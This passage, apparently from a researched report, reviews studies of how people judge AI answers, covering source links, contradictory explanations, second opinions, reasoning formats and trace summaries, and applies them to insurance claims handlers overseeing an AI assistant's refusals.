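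Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, so any benefit they got from the sources came without reading them. People may have been reassured just by seeing links and worried when there were none, since 29 participants wrote that they had rejected answers with no sources. Judging answers by whether they have links is risky, because an assistant can attach links to any answer.

Opening a source was associated with better decisions. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, and nearly two-thirds of their answers were still wrong. The links were real and relevant, and mostly led to accurate information. The manager with the sensor report would have worse sources, since the best model in Onweller and colleagues'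 test cited pages that supported its claims only 77% of the time.

Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained statements that could not both be true. In the Brazil example, the assistant answered yes, then gave the population as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose naturally and affected only three questions, so something else about those questions might explain part of the difference. But the result fits the finding that readers are fairly good at spotting contradictions, and it suggests that a summariser that removes a contradiction from a trace may also remove the handler's best reason to doubt the answer.

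### Second opinions

In three earlier experiments with a simpler kind of AI model, Lu and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to decide whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. All the workers saw the predictions of a model that was right on 15 of the 20.

In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw another worker's judgement of every review. The researchers chose workers who agreed with the model about 77%, 50% or 30% of the time. Overreliance fell and underreliance rose, especially when the second opinion often disagreed with the model. Overall accuracy didn't change significantly, but participants took longer and became more confident in their correct decisions.

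In the second experiment, with 516 people, participants reacted in much the same way when the researchers presented the second opinions as coming from another AI model. In two of the four versions with second opinions, accuracy was significantly lower than without them.

Underreliance rose because the second opinions were often wrong when they disagreed with the model. The model was wrong on only five reviews, so a second opinion that disagreed with it on 10 must have been wrong on at least five of those, and one that disagreed on 14 must have been wrong on at least nine. A person who gives weight to every disagreement will therefore abandon many right answers.

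In the third experiment, 336 people could request a second opinion by clicking a button. Underreliance still rose overall, and the fall in overreliance was no longer significant. The researchers then compared the 31 people who had used the button at least once, and whose second opinions usually agreed with the model, with similar participants who had no button. Overreliance was 47% among the 31 and 61% among those without the button, with no significant rise in underreliance. This is encouraging, but the comparison was exploratory and the group was small and had chosen to ask. The 31 were also not very good at knowing when to ask, requesting a second opinion on 51% of the reviews the model got wrong and 47% of those it got right.

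This makes the insurer's plan to have handlers resolve splits between three models look less attractive. In the example with correlated errors, the models split on 115 of 1,000 questions, and the majority was wrong on 5 of those. A handler who settles each split correctly 80% of the time would correct 4 of the 5 wrong majority answers but overturn 22 of the 110 right ones, leaving 23 wrong. An insurer that already followed the majority would be better off leaving the splits alone unless the handler was right more than about 96% of the time. An insurer that had used only one model would still gain, because that model was wrong on 40 of the 115 questions.

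### Reasoning that is easier to check

The layout of reasoning can make it easier or harder to check. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested six formats on 50 people recruited through announcements in university classes. GPT-5 produced the reasoning for arithmetic, factual and logic problems, and the researchers planted one error in some versions.

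| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on sound reasoning | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common result of several attempts, with an agreement score | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

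Plain steps gave the best results on both measures of error-finding, while the most popular format, which included an explicit plan, did badly on both. Participants judged the formats more accurately on narrower questions. The format they most often named as best for locating errors came second at that task, although it also produced the most false alarms.

The false-alarm rates come from about 25 judgements each, so 7.7% and 19.2% probably represent two and five people. The difference in errors located is much larger and more believable. But every participant saw the same problem in all six formats, some with the error and some without. They could have found the error by comparing versions, which a handler normally can't do because they have only one.

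These explanations were also very short, averaging fewer than four steps, while raw traces can run to thousands of words. In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) tried to make long traces manageable. Their system uses a second model to divide a DeepSeek-R1 trace into phases, then label and summarise each one. Readers see the phases as blocks or on a timeline and can click through to the original text. One test question asked for the number of years between two medieval events, which takes one subtraction, but more than 88% of the steps in the trace were refinement and checking.

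Eighteen people from a university, 11 of them in computer science or engineering, each used the plain text and both visual layouts, with a different problem each time. They understood the model's reasoning more accurately with either visual layout than with the plain text, and felt that it took less effort. The layouts also let a reader check their summaries against the full trace, which a provider's summary does not. But most of the comprehension questions were about the trace, such as when the model became confident or whether it verified its answer. A handler might correctly describe how the assistant arrived at "gradual seepage" and still not notice that nobody had looked up the add-ons.

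### Would trained staff do better?

Chen and colleagues suggest that experts could be harder to mislead because they are more confident in their own knowledge, or easier to mislead if the AI's reasoning uses the authoritative language of their field. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work by Schaffer and others in which explanations led to automation bias among people who reported being more familiar with the task.

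The most important difference is probably how much the person can check. Palod and colleagues and Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most participants couldn't answer, whereas the claims handler has the policy and the file. In the exam experiment, when people saw only the AI's answer, those who said they already knew the answer were right in 80% of their judgements, compared with 47% for those who couldn't solve the problem. The first group was small, but the difference suggests that a handler would do considerably better than the volunteers. The underwriter with an unexplained risk score of 71 can check less and is in much the same position as the volunteers.

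In the first second-opinion experiment, the median participant spent 176 seconds on the whole task, or less than nine seconds on each review of nearly 300 words. That is too fast to read them properly, so the results describe how people use a second opinion when they have barely looked at the case. A doctor with 24 patients may sometimes work this quickly, but a handler with 20 minutes for a disputed file should read it more carefully.

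Volunteers also risked only a few cents, while a handler is accountable for the refusals she sends. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025), a qualitative study of 192 people, found that perceived risk and the stakes of a decision affect how far users trust a model. That suggests staff would check more carefully when a mistake would be serious. The setting can also change behaviour. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud as they worked with ChatGPT, and their rate of clicking on sources was 63.8%, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. The tasks differed, but having to account for each step may make people check more.

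Staff could also become less careful at work than the volunteers were. The AI was wrong half the time in two of these experiments and a quarter of the time in the film-review experiments. If only 4% of an assistant's refusals are wrong, a handler may stop looking closely after a few months of mostly sound ones. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether that happens.

In the Medicare trial in Texas, clinicians apparently approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not, so trained reviewers can disagree with an AI system often when reviewing its decisions is their job. But the figures don't show how many of those approvals were right, or whether a different display would have led to better decisions.

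An insurer can test its own handlers, but it would need many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 50% to 40%, it would need nearly 400 wrong refusals for each display it compares, even if every judgement were independent. At an error rate of 4%, that means about 10,000 claims per display. Planting errors in a special set of files would be much quicker, but handlers who meet an error in every second file will be warier than usual. Slipping a few known wrong refusals into the ordinary queue each week for several months would be slower but more realistic. The insurer would have to stop any that a handler approves from reaching a customer.
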